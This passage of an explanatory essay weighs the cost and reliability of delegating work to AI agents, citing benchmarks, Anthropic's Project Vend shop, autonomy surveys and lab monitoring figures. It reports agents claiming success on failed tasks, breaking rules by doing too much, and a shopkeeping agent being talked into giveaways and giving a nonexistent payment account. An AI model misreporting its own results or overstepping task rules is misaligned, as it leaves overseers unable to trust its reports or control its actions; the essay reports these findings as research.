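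Suppose an agent costs $2 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, and Maya's time is worth $60 an hour. Making a list of sights near the Lisbon hotel would take her 45 minutes, or $45. If the list is wrong, she loses about $10 on a wasted tram ride. Booking the whole trip would take her an hour, or $60. An uncaught booking mistake would cost $2,000 in new tickets and rooms at last-minute prices. If she catches a mistake before the agent pays, she does the booking herself. A quick check takes 3 minutes and catches half of the failures, while a careful one takes 15 minutes and catches 95%.

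| Task | Agent | Checking | Caught failures | Missed failures | Total | Doing it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sights, no check | $2 | $0 | $0 | $1 | $3 | $45 |
| Trip, no check | $2 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $202 | $60 |
| Trip, quick check | $2 | $3 | $3 | $100 | $108 | $60 |
| Trip, careful check | $2 | $15 | $5.70 | $10 | $32.70 | $60 |

Although the agent succeeds 90% of the time at both tasks, Maya should let it make the list without checking the result, but let it book the trip only if she checks the booking carefully. If that check took 45 minutes instead of 15, the total cost would be $62.70, and she would do better to book the trip herself.

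Even with a more reliable agent, Maya would do better to hand over the trip unchecked than to do it herself only if the agent succeeded more than 97.1% of the time. Between 97.1% and 99.2%, the agent would be good enough to do the job alone, but she would still save money by checking its work carefully. Above 99.2%, the check would cost more than it saved. A lot of professional work may stay in the middle range for some time, because the losses from a missed mistake are large and a competent reviewer can find most mistakes in much less time than the work took.

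### Tests built from paid work

Several benchmarks now use tasks people were paid to do, or close copies of them, so their success rates estimate $s$ better than scores on puzzles or short computer tasks do.

| Test | Work | Who or what judges it | Early best result | Recent best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
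| GDPval | 220 public tasks from 44 occupations | Experts | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public tasks in version 1.1 | Mostly programs | 24.0% (June 2026, version 1) | 47.5% (late 2026, version 1.1) |
| AutomationBench | 657 private office tasks | Programs | Below 10% (April 2026) | 43% to 68%, depending on the department (December 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index has the most demanding standard. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

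The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the rise to 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, a negligible difference. Part of the improvement came from a better harness, in which a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs.

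The work often looked better than it was. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed block. An automated judge tended to miss such faults because finding them requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%.

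A client would also have to pay for the failures. The average project was worth about $580, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each one. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computing alone, not counting the cost of checking the work. The real figure is lower because many projects finish under the limit, and a client who knew which projects suited the agent could spend much less per acceptable result. But choosing them is difficult because agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, unlike on the software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons.

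Agents do far better on GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Professionals with an average of about 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a sales presentation or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 six months later.

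That is several times the highest rate on the Remote Labor Index, though from a different model. The two benchmarks also test very different work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the agent receives the relevant files and a precise request. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often call for animation, audio or 3D models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on both tests to rise with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that agents can take over a profession. A large part of an ordinary job is finding out what the client needs and where the files are.

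### Finished tasks and partial credit

*Agents' Last Exam* covers 55 fields of computer-based work, from finance to brain imaging. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to take a cheetah from one video and insert it convincingly into a race in another. Programs check most of the results against hidden reference files. Many tasks have a basic requirement that the agent must meet to earn any points. In a machining plan, for example, the tool must never collide with the workpiece.

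In June the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, finished 24.0% of about 150 public tasks, but none of the tasks in the hardest group. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, and found that roughly three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the specialist software a professional would use.

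OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists 59.3% for *Agents' Last Exam*, which includes partial credit, and 41.4% for AutomationBench, which counts finished tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam* shows that Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks, at a little over $7 each.

The newer version of Agents' Last Exam has different tasks. Astra completed 42.6% of them on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard from late November, so about eight points of the apparent progress since the first version may come from the change of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 47.5%, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen 4 less than a point behind. With only 122 tasks, that is too small a difference to rank the three.

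*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is the closest to ordinary office administration. Its tasks are based on patterns from Zapier, a company that connects business software. The agent works through programming interfaces and can't ask anyone questions.

In one task, a salesperson reports that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed and asks the agent to record it and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies with similar names. The spreadsheets contain old exchange rates and an outdated classification of the customer. The rules about whom to notify are in an email that the request doesn't mention. They require an extra message if the customer has a serious complaint open, and this customer has one filed under its parent company. An agent fails if it updates the wrong record, uses an old rate or emails a team that shouldn't hear about the deal.

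By December, the best model in each department completed 68% of the tasks in marketing and in operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in customer support and 43% in personnel, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Different models led in different departments.

Many failures come from agents doing too much. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* separately measures the objectives an agent completes and the rules it breaks. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of the objectives, but its score fell to 77.8% once violations counted against it. Agents also often report success when they have failed. In one analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that agents reported the task as done in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

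### A month in charge of a shop

Benchmarks give the agent a task, but a worker near the bottom of the autonomy table also has to decide what needs doing. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this in spring 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

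Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. One day it also claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

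Most of these decisions would have been easy for the model as separate questions. For a month, though, the agent had to keep to its goal of making a profit while friendly people repeatedly asked for favours. It once agreed that an employee discount made no sense when nearly all its customers were employees and said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

Anthropic published the results of a second round in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and shops in two more cities. Weekly losses became rare. The company found that procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a great deal. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to enforce discipline, helped much less and usually approved the lenient treatment it was meant to limit. Claudius also nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions at a later date for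 a fixed price, which American law has prohibited since 1958. It stopped when a member of staff pointed this out.

The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick Claudius, so they weren't typical. The experiment is still useful because it tests an agent that chooses its own tasks. Claudius could do most parts of the job, but people had to notice when the business was going wrong and change the rules.

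### How long people leave agents alone

Companies mostly limit how much their agents do without human involvement. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in detail. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Builders had often limited the agents deliberately to make them more reliable, so the ten-step figure reflects how much they trusted the agents more than what the models could do. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

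Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds between a person's messages. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. As people gained experience, they moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

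Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved delegating something consequential, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People may still check this work, for example by reading every line of a contract they asked for.

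Handing over tasks can also change the work that remains. Anthropic calculated what would be left of various jobs without the tasks people already use Claude for. Travel agents would lose much of the complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payments. The person booking Maya and Thomas's trip might then spend the day confirming purchases that an AI agent had planned. That job would require less skill, but it would still be necessary as long as payment is the riskiest step.

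### AI work inside the AI companies

The companies that make the models have the strongest reasons to automate their own work, and they have skilled staff and early access to new systems. If autonomous workers are close, they should appear at these companies first.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between a person and the model, but Claude worked fully alone on none of the tasks the company measured.

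To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. A model could easily overrate or underrate its own contribution. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, since a small improvement can move a large group of tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

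IT之家 also reports that in August, a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A later review marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. Engineers separately examine the work they asked for, but software now does nearly all of the monitoring for dangerous behaviour.

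Choosing what to work on has been harder to hand over to AI. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI can write most of a company's new code without working autonomously. Google's models generated 75% of its new code, which developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. The agent needed no such help with the rest. The laboratory had found no significant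 acceleration in its overall progress.

A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help has kept progress steady while the research has become harder. AI doing much of the work doesn't necessarily mean that the work gets done faster.

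### Can an agent learn the job?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that autonomous workers will arrive slowly. Companies have to reorganise their work around AI, they argue, so it will take decades to spread, as electricity and the internet did. They also distrust benchmarks as evidence about jobs. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and the work they do is harder to test.

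Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and rarely write down. An experienced travel agent may know that a certain hotel's "accessible" rooms have a step in the shower, though no document mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to spend more of their time specifying tasks and supervising AI, which would become the main human jobs.

The failures that Sun and colleagues classified fit this argument, since most came from agents not knowing how professionals approach the work. But within eight months, scores on AutomationBench rose from below 10% to more than half of the tasks in several departments, even though its rules are scattered across old emails and spreadsheets. Agents are evidently getting better at finding written knowledge, so the sceptics' case is strongest where nobody has recorded what the agent needs to know.

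Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, raised a related objection in June 2025. He argued that human employees become useful mainly because they learn from their mistakes on the job, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending them away, and giving written notes to the next student. He did not expect an AI to learn a job as easily as a person does until about 2032.

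Agents can now keep running notes to carry facts from one session to the next, for example that a hotel's shower has a step. Notes help less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of two layouts a client will prefer.

The time it takes to check AI's work is the other main obstacle. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Part of the extra time went into reviewing and correcting the AI's code. The tools have improved greatly since then, and in February 2026 METR said that programmers were probably now faster with AI. METR couldn't measure the gain well because many people no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Scientists may face the same checking problem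 on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in research.

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

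Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for the delegation rule. A computer can check a formal proof at almost no cost and catch nearly every mistake, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so an agent can be useful even if it fails 99 times out of 100. AI research shares some of these advantages, because researchers can run an experiment and see whether the new model scores higher. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for AI research than for running a shop or booking a trip, where finding out whether a decision was right may take weeks and cost money.

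If agents match the best AI researchers, they could work on the remaining obstacles themselves, including how to learn on the job. Sceptics can reply that a better learner would still need time inside each company to learn what the staff know, and that someone would still have to decide when to trust it to make payments.
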